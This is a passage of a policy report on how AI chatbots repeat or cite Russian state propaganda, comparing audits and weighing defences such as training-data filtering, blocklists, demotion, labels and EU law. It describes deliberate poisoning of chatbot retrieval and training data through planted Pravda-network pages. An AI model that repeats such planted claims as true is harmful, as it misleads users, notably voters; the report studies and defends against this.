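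GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot attributed it and warned the reader. When asked about Volnoye, Claude gave the Russian defence ministry's announcement that Russia had taken the village, then explained that all the reports came from Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral once answered only that Russia had taken the village. Both answers count as repeating the claim, though they would leave a reader with very different impressions.

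GDI also reports that, of the claims each model repeated, Claude presented 28% as true and Mistral 48%. Multiplying these by the repetition rates shows that Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (0.70 × 0.28) and Mistral in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48). These figures make a better comparison with NewsGuard's 33%, and they show a difference between two models with nearly identical repetition rates.

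A chatbot can cite a state source without endorsing false claims, for example when it accurately reports what a Russian ministry announced. In the April 2025 test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a false claim. In the Latvian study, the answers were generally factual even though more than a third of the Russian-language ones cited a hostile-state source.

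The highest citation figure comes from the FDD memo *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026). It found that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses" to questions about international conflicts, as quoted in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The memo used "propaganda" to describe the outlets cited, so the figure does not mean that 57% of answers contained a false claim.

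Links to Pravda sites can do harm even in answers that don't support the sites' claims. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site's claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes an invented story seem more credible than it is. Demos similarly found that 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without mentioning that a sanctioned organisation was involved.

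Careful evaluators can classify the same answer differently. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Six paragraphs down, it added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did not count this as a debunk, but an auditor using GDI's categories might have put it among the flagged answers.

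The choice of measure also changes which company looks best. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. GDI found that Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral but presented fewer of their claims as true. An auditor who counted only sources would have rated Claude worse than Mistral. Counting links can also miss sources. Claude sometimes searched the web without leaving citations, so GDI had to infer its sources from the wording of its answers.

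### Languages and model versions

ISD concluded that the language of a question had little effect. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. But ISD did not test Russian. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did, and found that the rate for Russian-language answers was more than eight times the rate for Latvian ones. They also found a rate of 20.9% for Russian-language answers about the Swedish election, so the pattern is not limited to Latvia, although Latvia's Russian-language media seem to have made it stronger there.

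That result fits what Waight and colleagues found about state media and a state's own language, although the Latvian study concerned retrieval. It also limits the conclusions from English-only tests, such as those by NPR and by Alyukov and colleagues. A voter in Riga who asks in Russian may get noticeably different sources than a neighbour who asks in Latvian.

Some language differences may come from the company that built the chatbot. A researcher writing in the Kyiv Independent asked six models about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to respond to 86% of the English questions. A deliberate choice by the developer might explain that combination better than planted web pages would.

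Companies often complain that researchers tested the wrong product. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model available only to developers, rather than the public ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from a finished product that has its own checks. These objections are partly fair, because few members of the public use raw models directly. But other businesses build products on such models, and those products may have fewer safeguards than ChatGPT.

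Differences between models can be large. The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models and had the answers scored from 1 to 5 for resistance to Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Anthropic's models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Anthropic's ranking calls for some caution because another of its Claude models scored the answers, although disinformation experts had first checked that model's judgement.

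A chatbot can also contradict itself. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer, from a denial to a flat confirmation. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's verdicts differed between repeated runs 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. Asking each question only once can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

NPR and NewsGuard found that six popular chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time in July 2026, compared with 48.2% for ten chatbots in March 2025. Both tests used 15 stories, but some of the gain comes from the later test being easier, since it left out the malign prompts and several of the smaller chatbots.

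Retesting old questions can make a model look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the problem in NewsGuard's complaint about timing. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. An auditor who repeated those queries now would find no failures, even if Microsoft had changed nothing else.

### What fifteen questions can show

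Suppose an auditor picks 15 false stories at random from a large pool and asks a chatbot one question about each, and the chatbot repeats five of the stories. The observed rate is 33%, but another 15 stories would probably give a different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% range of roughly 15% to 58%.

A headline figure of "one in three" could plausibly come from a chatbot whose true rate is at either end of that range. If the true rate were 15%, an auditor would still see five or more repeats about one time in sixteen. If it were 58%, an auditor would see five or fewer about one time in twenty.

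NewsGuard collected 450 answers about only 15 stories. If the answers were independent, the interval around 33.5% would be about 29% to 38%. But when one chatbot repeats a false story, another is more likely to repeat it too, especially if both find the same web pages. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per story and ρ measures how alike those answers are.

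Here m is 30. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the divisor would be 6.8, and the 450 answers would carry as much information as about 66 independent ones. The interval would be roughly 23% to 46%, and wider if the chatbots agreed more closely.

Most of the other audits also used few distinct questions. Alyukov and colleagues used 13, so their 5% failure rate is less certain than 416 answers might suggest. Gemini alone produced two-thirds of the 21 failures. ISD used 15 questions, each translated into four more languages. GDI's 128 answers per model would amount to 16 questions if it asked each one eight times, as it did with Volnoye. The 86% for Yandex's Alice appears to be six facts out of seven, for which the same formula gives a range of 49% to 97%.

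With 6,000 questions, Greene and Shapiro reduce this kind of error to about one percentage point. But no formula corrects for a biased choice of questions. NewsGuard picked stories it knew were circulating, GDI picked subjects with little coverage, and neither tried to draw a random sample of what people ask.

### From failure rates to exposure

To know how many people see planted claims, one would have to multiply the failure rate for each kind of question by the number of times people ask it. Only the companies have the second number. The following figures are invented, and describe one day of use of an imaginary chatbot:

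| Kind of question (invented figures) | Questions asked | Failure rate | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions about a planted story | 1,000 | 33% | 330 |
| Other questions about the war | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 9,799,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.013% | 1,330 |

An auditor who tested only the narrow questions would report a failure rate of 33%, while about one in 7,500 of all answers is false. Most of the false answers would come from ordinary questions about the war, where the failure rate looks negligible. A small improvement on those questions could prevent more false answers than a large improvement on questions about obscure rumours.

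Google made a version of this argument to NPR, calling the test queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Google is probably right, but it could settle the matter by publishing how often people ask such questions. In NPR's comparison, chatbots left a false narrative unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

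Web traffic gives a rough idea of scale. According to figures in Espreso, ChatGPT and Claude each sent fewer than 5,000 visits in one quarter to Sputnikglobe.com, a version of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Together they accounted for about 6% of the site's visits from links on other sites. Claude alone supplied close to 10% of such visits to News Pravda. These audiences are small, but the figures exclude people who read a chatbot's answer without clicking a link.

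Low average exposure can also hide exposure at a critical time. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Such an episode would barely change a yearly average, but the people asking may have been deciding how to vote.

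### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues tried to find out why chatbots cite Pravda sites. They reasoned that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its links should turn up in answers to many kinds of question. If data voids were responsible, the links should appear only where better sources were missing. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of them, and the other 20 came from questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that closely matched Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none.

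This is good evidence against the network having spread through chatbots' answers generally, but it is less useful for deciding whether anyone had deliberately manipulated them. Planted pages rank best in data voids, so a propagandist who targeted retrieval would get links on those same subjects. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially.

Alyukov and colleagues mostly agree with NewsGuard about how a false story gets into a chatbot's answer. In Lawfare in June 2025, NewsGuard's Sadeghi also explained the problem through data voids, which she said state actors fill deliberately. The two sides disagree about how often somebody intended the story to get in, and about how worried the public should be. Alyukov and colleagues fear that exaggerating Russian influence helps the propagandists, who like to exaggerate it themselves.

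Other research supports the part they agree on. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

The Latvian study fits this account less well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void should not exist. This may be partly because a subject can be well covered in Latvian but thinly in Russian. Chatbots may also be unable to read much of the good coverage, for the reasons FDD gives. Or a search engine may rank a Russian state agency highly because it is large, long established and free to read.

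Alyukov and colleagues counted links to one covert network and endorsements of known falsehoods, whereas the Latvian study counted citations to any hostile-state source, in answers that were mostly accurate. Data voids could well explain most of the false answers while ordinary search rankings explain most of the citations.

Neither study provides much evidence about training-data poisoning, because the chatbots could search the web and their answers mix what the model learned in training with what it found in the search. Better evidence on training comes from DFRLab, which got a model with downloadable weights to reproduce some Pravda and RT material almost word for word. Even that does not show that the Pravda network was responsible, because the network copies its articles from other outlets and the model could have learned the wording from the originals.

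Demos presents the strongest case that somebody is deliberately targeting retrieval. It traced citations of the Foundation to Battle Injustice's content to 437 different links, which could make one organisation's claims look like the findings of many. It also found that 98% of the foundation's web pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because websites usually permit crawling unless their owners forbid it. The flyingpenguin post accepts that the chatbots cited the material but argues that Demos failed to show that Russia had designed it for machines.

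In the Latvian study, citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election. The researchers take this as a sign that retrieval practices mattered more than a coordinated campaign. A campaign timed to the vote should have caused a rise, but a network that publishes at full capacity all year might not.

Together, the audits suggest that chatbots cite overt state media more often than the Pravda network, which accounted for 1% of hostile-state citations in Latvia and only two links in ISD's 300 answers. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users content from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has blocked since 2022.

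Planted text still causes more errors than its share of citations would suggest, because it is more likely to be made up. However, it can be difficult to prove that it caused a given error. In September 2026, three Armenian journalists asked four chatbots whether world-famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, a story started by fake videos of two rock singers (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. Yet one of Claude's answers named a different musician, Serj Tankian, and the journalists could find no such criticism by him. Claude may have picked up a wider rumour or made the example up.

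A rule against covert planting would therefore not affect most of the citations in the Latvian study. Blocking state outlets' own domains would miss reposted copies, as it would in Chinese. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in three languages, each time linking to a little-known Azerbaijani website that had reposted it.

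## What could developers be required to do to evaluate their sources?

A developer can leave an unreliable site's pages out of the training data, block or demote the site when a chatbot searches the web, or tell the reader how weak the evidence for a claim is. Most of these measures are already in voluntary use, but researchers have tested few of them, mostly on a small scale.

### Excluding known sites from training

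The simplest duty would be to exclude known propaganda domains. A program compares the address of every crawled page with a list and drops the matches, which takes very little computation compared with training. If analysts discover in December that a site belongs to a propaganda network, a developer can still drop pages crawled in June, provided training has not started.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a similar procedure with a different purpose. They were building an open Swiss model and, to respect site owners' wishes, removed pages from sites that now refuse AI crawlers, even if the owners had allowed crawling when Common Crawl saved those pages.

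The Latvian company Tilde filtered state propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) say they believe no developer had done this before.

The team first removed blacklisted domains in every language, including outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. The team then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. That left 77.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of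 Russian, almost three times as much as Ukrainian.

Tilde describes removing sanctioned domains as a legal obligation. It justifies the topic filter by arguing that Russian law suppresses one side of the debate, since people who publicly oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore overrepresent the official view, whoever wrote them. This argument is reasonable, and it fits Waight and colleagues' finding that Chinese state text spreads far beyond official domains. But no law required the topic filter, so using it was the company's own judgement.

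The topic filter's main weakness is that it selects documents by subject and ignores their point of view. An exiled Russian newspaper and a Kremlin news agency use many of the same words when they report on a battle. Tilde probably deleted some independent journalism and uncontroversial history along with the propaganda. The team acknowledges that it may have lost cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

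Nobody knows whether the filtering made TildeOpen's answers less slanted. The team did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, because training one model had taken about 1.5 million hours of processor time. They also did not test for political bias, because most of the model's languages lack suitable tests, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. The Estonian benchmark that The Decoder describes, with questions covering 14 propaganda narratives, would be a good first test. Tilde would first have to adapt the model to answer questions, because it has released only a base model that continues text.

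The paper does show that a fairly small company can filter its data this way and still produce a capable model. TildeOpen predicted text in Slavic languages written in Cyrillic 3–6% better than three comparable models. To measure the filter's own effect, a regulator could pay for two much smaller models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

### Why lists fall behind

A domain list stops covering an outlet when its operator moves to a new domain. RT registered a mirror site, swentr.site, on 6 March 2022, within days of the EU's ban, and DFRLab could still open it from inside the EU in April 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* examined links that RT's and Sputnik's official accounts posted on X and Telegram in 2024, and found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts and podcasts. The outlets advertise these alternatives to keep their audiences,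 so the people who maintain domain lists can find them too.

Some sites are easier to track than others when they move to new addresses. The German, French, Dutch and Spanish Pravda editions in DFRLab's report all have addresses under news-pravda.com, so a single blocklist entry can block them all. RT's mirrors use new domains but share IP addresses (the numbers that identify servers) with rt.com. A program could look for such matches, although unrelated sites sometimes share an IP address too.

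An invented example illustrates the trade-offs. A network runs 200 sites, each publishing 100 pages a day. Every week it opens five new sites and abandons five old ones. Over four weeks, 40 genuine sites, such as those of local radio stations, also carry 100 of its articles each, alongside 5,000 pages of their own. The network's text therefore appears on 564,000 pages over those four weeks.

The number of pages that a list misses on the network's own sites each day is the number of sites opened per day, times the days needed to list a site, times the pages each site publishes per day. If listing takes four weeks, that is 5/7 × 28 × 100, or 2,000 pages a day. Suppose that analysts can cut the delay to one week, but in their hurry also list two innocent sites with 5,000 pages each:

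| Policy (invented figures for four weeks) | Network text blocked | Network text missed | Genuine pages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| List new sites after four weeks | 504,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| List new sites after one week | 546,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| Also list the 40 genuine sites | 550,000 | 14,000 | 210,000 |

Working faster is worthwhile. Listing the genuine sites catches 4,000 more pages of propaganda but also blocks another 200,000 pages unrelated to the network, so it is not worth doing.

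DFRLab documented a real case of this kind. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was catastrophic. They cited an article on the website of Radio Prima, a Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place. Blocking a list of Pravda sites would remove the twenty copies but leave the original. Adding Radio Prima to the list would also block all its entertainment coverage. A developer could block only the one article, but somebody would have to find it first.

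Delays in listing new sites matter less for training than for retrieval. Over two years the imaginary network would open 520 new sites, and even the slow list would miss only the latest 20 when training began. But one page from a new site may be enough to mislead a chatbot that searches the web, so a list that catches 97% of the pages could still fail to protect it.

### Removing sites from search results

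GDI proposes that chatbot operators remove sites attributed to hostile states from their search results, using a continually updated "dynamic exclusion list". It tested a fixed list of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers when they weren't excluded and in only one when they were. But Claude agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 of 34 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, a difference too small to show whether the list had any effect on agreement.

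The experiment therefore shows that a list can remove sites, but it does not show whether the answers become more accurate. Copies on unlisted sites may have supplied the same claims, or Claude may have accepted the question's assumptions. GDI did not test continual updating, which is the main feature of the proposal and probably the most expensive. GDI calls the list a partial solution.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports a second experiment, with a more impressive result. The experiment tested a system that combined the company's ratings of 35,000 publishers with its database of debunked claims. If a question or answer matched a known false claim, the system gave the model NewsGuard's rebuttal to use. Leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of answers to 30 prompts, while the protected model never did.

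NewsGuard sells both datasets, and its system appears to have had the right answers to these prompts in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a story that has just appeared. Even for familiar stories, zero failures in 30 answers is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, by the Wilson formula.

Still, the two experiments suggest that giving a model a correction helps more than just hiding bad pages from it. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and questions. Researchers could test it cheaply by running the same questions with the list alone, the debunks alone, and both.

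### Ranking sources down

An operator can also keep a source in the search results but rank it lower. Suppose a search engine multiplies a page's relevance by the reliability of its source. A state news agency's article with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, while a newspaper article with a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.54 and come first. If no newspaper has covered the subject, the agency's article would come first despite its low score.

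Demotion therefore suits well-covered subjects, such as the Latvian election, but would do little in a data void. Neither GDI nor NewsGuard tested demotion separately.

RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists citation counts, institutional affiliation and how well a document fits the topic among the possible signals for reliability scores. A big state news agency would do well on all of these, since many sites cite it and it is an official institution. A useful score would also have to include the outlet's accuracy record and editorial independence, which people have to judge.

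A developer could instead start from a list of outlets it trusts. DFRLab notes that Ukrainian civil society groups publish "White Lists" of accurate media. With such a list, a propagandist gains nothing by opening a new site, because unlisted sites get no preference. But an honest new publication also gets no preference until somebody reviews it.

### Labels

Labelling state-affiliated sources leaves them available and tells the reader who runs them. GDI thinks a chatbot may cite even a sanctioned site if it names the source and gives enough context. Chatbots don't do this reliably, even in easy cases. The Insider describes tests by Reporters Without Borders in June and August 2026 in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised RT and Sputnik articles on request without consistently mentioning the sanctions on those outlets.

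A label based on a site's domain would miss reposted articles. Naming the source may not be enough either. One of Mistral's answers about Volnoye named the Russian defence ministry as the source but still began with "Yes". A rule should probably cover the wording of the answer, so that the chatbot attributes the claim to the ministry instead of confirming it. The audits assessed only the answers, so they don't show whether readers would notice the difference.

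### Independent corroboration

Developers could require a chatbot to find at least two independent sources before it states a contested claim as fact. Counting pages would not be enough. The Radio Prima story had thirty apparent sources, including the Telegram channels, but all of them led back to one article. Lawfare describes the same problem with Storm-1516, whose stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up.

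Software can group copies by finding shared runs of words, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news. This method would not catch the Radio Prima articles, which appeared in eleven languages. The chatbot would need to compare the articles' meaning, or detect that they all credited the same station. Current models can probably do both, though it would make each answer slower and more expensive.

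The main drawback of requiring corroboration is that chatbots would have to leave out true stories that only one outlet has reported. A newspaper's scoop has no corroboration on the first morning, and a local paper's story may never get any. It would be better to let chatbots report such claims and name the source.

### Warning or declining

A chatbot can tell users when only weak sources exist, as Claude did about Volnoye. GDI found that when Claude repeated a false or contested claim, it flagged or contradicted the claim 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral. A regulator could reasonably ask Mistral to do this more often, since a competitor already does. Warnings about weak sources would also appear in the answers that need them, since *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found Pravda links only in responses to narrow questions with few good sources.

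Requiring chatbots to decline to answer is more drastic. In tests by Reporters Without Borders, only Meta AI refused to provide content from the sanctioned outlets. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot, Vibe, resisted at first but provided it after repeated requests. The organisation takes Meta's refusal as proof that compliance is technically possible. That is true when the user asks for RT by name, but recognising RT's text on another site is much harder.

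If chatbots refused every question with weak sources, people asking about real events in places with little news coverage would get no answer. Many would turn to an ordinary search engine, where false stories went unchallenged more often than in chatbots, according to NPR's comparison. Warning users that the sources are weak seems the better default, though chatbots could perhaps refuse requests that only ask for a sanctioned outlet's articles.

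### What the large developers say

The large developers describe their practices only in general terms. According to InternetUA, OpenAI said after the Demos audit that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content. OpenAI also said it works to detect covert influence campaigns. Mistral said it takes disinformation extremely seriously and constantly improves its detection.

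Their technical documents aren't much more specific. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes filtering training data to reduce personal information and harmful content. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 mentions removing duplicates and classifying text. A regulator could not tell from either description whether a Pravda page would get through the filters.

### What the law already requires

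The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to evaluate their sources in Annex XI, which lists what providers of general-purpose models must document. They must explain how they obtained and selected their data, and describe their "measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources". The Act does not define unsuitability or set a minimum standard, so a provider could comply by accurately describing a weak filter. Providers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and the public does not see it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so TildeOpen is probably exempt.

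These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, but only for high-risk AI systems. The Act regulates systems mainly by their intended use, and "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and influencing elections. A general chatbot that repeats a false story about a candidate isn't intended to influence elections, so it falls outside the article even if the story changes votes.

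The 2026 amendments to the Act also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once the rules apply, providers could argue that publishing an article on the open web is not the kind of attack that Article 15 describes.

Government security guidance has a similar gap. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published advice on protecting AI data. They recommended using trusted sources, tracking where data came from, and checking files with digital signatures and hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the file). Signatures and hashes help against an intruder who tampers with a dataset, but not against the Pravda network, because developers who download its articles get them unaltered.

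The Act is much firmer about copyright. Article 53 requires providers to respect publishers who opt out of having their text mined, and Tilde's team cites this rule when explaining how it handled its data. The law therefore gives developers a much clearer reason to drop newspapers that have opted out than to drop propaganda.

### Reliable publishers are closing their sites to AI

Developers can meet a duty to prefer good sources only if they can get those sources. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may collect. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on thousands of sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Sixty per cent of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September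 2023.

The files somewhat overstate the difference between the two groups. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them. Some misinformation sites are therefore less open than their files suggest, perhaps because of general security settings.

Later counts show even more blocking among large publishers. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. Search Engine Journal reported from the same data that 71% blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked blocked Common Crawl, which supplies data to many developers.

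Blocking also varies by country. Thunderbit, a software vendor, found that 88% of the German news sites in its sample blocked AI crawlers and none of the Russian ones did. The Russian group may have been small, but the result fits the withdrawal of independent publishers that Li and colleagues found in English.

### Does the blocking make models worse?

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of one dataset to test how removing sources affects performance. Respecting every opt-out removed 8% of the text, and the average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed only slightly, from 42.5 to 42.8. When the researchers also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

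One reason is that other sites republish the news. Removing the New York Times and other blocking sites reduced the share of documents containing a long passage that matched a Times article only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Copies of reliable reporting get past a block much as state propaganda gets past a domain list.

But the models trained without opted-out data were worse at resisting facts that someone had altered to mislead them. This ability matters most against planted text, and Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models develop it. Their models were tiny by current standards and the opt-outs dated from January 2025, so the effect on a large model today could be bigger or smaller.

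The loss may be more serious in retrieval, where blocking can create data voids, but direct measurements are scarce. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, cites a study in which about one in six sources used by AI search tools was an AI-generated website. There is no comparable figure from before the blocking began, so how much blocking contributed to that share is unknown.

Publishers have recently gained more control over the two uses. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, announced in July 2026 that it would block training crawlers by default on pages with adverts. It had also planned to block Google's main crawler on sites that refused training, which could have removed those sites from Google's results. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare abandoned this second plan in September.

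Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes the replacement, a setting that lets a site refuse training but stay in search, under an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training, while fewer than 1% refuse search. This is a fairly good compromise for countering planted text, since a debunk is most useful when a chatbot can find it the same day. How much the setting helps will depend on whether the companies treat AI answers as part of search.

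### Paying for better sources

Licensing could bring some publishers back. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell et al., 2025) cites an estimated $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp. It adds that small newspapers, bloggers and government agencies can't realistically negotiate with every developer. Yet a small local outlet may be the only one that can fill a data void about its town.

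Cloudflare's new payment scheme might reach more of them. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains that publishers will earn money according to how often AI services use their work. Previously, a publisher received one payment for an article that a company crawled once and used a thousand times. A scheme open to every site would need some vetting, though, or it could also pay content farms and propagandists.

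Governments could also attach conditions to public funding. TildeOpen, for example, received EU and Latvian funding and computing time on a European supercomputer. Funders could require such projects to publish their source lists and train a small unfiltered model for comparison. The comparison would show how filtering affects the model, which Tilde could not afford to test.

Governments could also pay for journalism that is free to read and open to crawlers, particularly in languages where state media has few competitors. If developers blocked hostile state sources in Russian, for example, chatbots would still need independent reporting in Russian to cite instead. The outlets would need firm protection from the governments that fund them, and it would take years to build up enough reporting to make much difference.

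## Who should decide which sources are reliable?

Blocklists, rankings and labels all require somebody to judge the sources. Governments could publish official lists, and private raters such as NewsGuard already sell their judgements. AI developers can decide for themselves, as mostly happens now. Alternatively, reviewers could apply published criteria that any outlet can check, and outlets could appeal against the decisions. These groups often disagree because they judge different things, such as who owns an outlet, whether it behaves deceptively and whether it publishes falsehoods. An outlet can have a problem in one of these areas without having one in the others.

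### Ownership, conduct and accuracy

Judging a source by its ownership depends more on documents showing who controls the outlet than on opinions about its news, so it works well for outlets that publish openly and badly for covert ones. The EEAS attributed only 35% of the manipulation incidents it recorded in 2025 to a state (29% to Russia and 6% to China).

Judging sources by their conduct means looking for a hidden origin, false authorship or coordinated copying. Analysts can often find these without knowing who is responsible. The EEAS groups incidents that share techniques and infrastructure into "information manipulation sets", whose operator may remain unknown. VIGINUM showed that the Pravda sites were linked without identifying who paid for them. But a state broadcaster that publishes under its own name would pass this test.

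Accuracy is the criterion that matters most to readers, but it is also the slowest to check and the easiest to dispute. A source's record, good or bad, doesn't establish whether its next article is true.

| Example | Ownership | Conduct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster with legal guarantees of independence | Fails if funding counts; passes if editorial control counts | Passes | Usually passes |
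| Russian state agency reporting a decree the president really signed | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pravda site copying that report | Unclear | Fails | Passes |
| Exiled Russian newspaper that opposes sanctions on Russia | Passes | Passes | Depends on its reporting |
| Private site inventing a scandal under its owner's real name | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The exiled newspaper is the easiest source to treat unfairly. Opposing sanctions does not make it fail any of the tests, but a judge looking for "Kremlin-aligned" content might list it anyway, because a shared opinion is much easier to detect than government control. Any rule should state that agreeing with a government is not evidence of working for it.

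Reliability also depends on the question, but a blocklist removes a source whatever the user asks. A statement from Russia's defence ministry is the best source available on whether the ministry has claimed to control Volnoye, but it is evidence from an interested party if the user asks whether Russia does control it.

### Government lists

A government can compel witnesses, use intelligence and defend its decisions in court. For example, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted a ban on Russian state broadcasters on 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. RT's French channel sued a week later, and the General Court of the European Union ruled against it in July in *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022).

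The judges first examined who controlled RT France. A Moscow association funded almost entirely from the Russian state budget held all of the channel's shares, and the RT group's editor-in-chief had described it as an "information arm" for use against the West in wartime. At the hearing, the judges asked whether any law or public act guaranteed the channel's editorial independence, and RT France could not name one. They then reviewed its broadcasts from 24 to 27 February, in which many guests called the invasion defensive and presenters rarely objected.

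This is a good way to tell a state mouthpiece from a public broadcaster. The BBC also depends on public money, but it could have answered the judges' question by presenting its Royal Charter.

The court dealt more briefly with the audience's rights. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. Any limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the freedom, serve a recognised public interest and be proportionate. RT France argued that the ban also violated the public's right to receive its programmes. The judges replied in a single paragraph that if the EU could justifiably stop the broadcasts, it could all the more justifiably limit the right to receive them. That seems too quick, because somebody in Lyon who wants to know what Moscow tells French viewers has an interest that doesn't depend on RT's. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof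 (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, also criticised the court's reasoning and called the judgment arguably "deeply-problematic".

Even those who accept the judgment should hesitate to use it as a precedent for a general list of unreliable sources. The judges relied on the extraordinary first days of a war, on the ban on war propaganda in international law, and on the temporary nature of the measures. They also noted that television affects people more immediately than print. A permanent list of websites that chatbots may paraphrase would need a different justification. (The temporary ban still applied more than four years later.)

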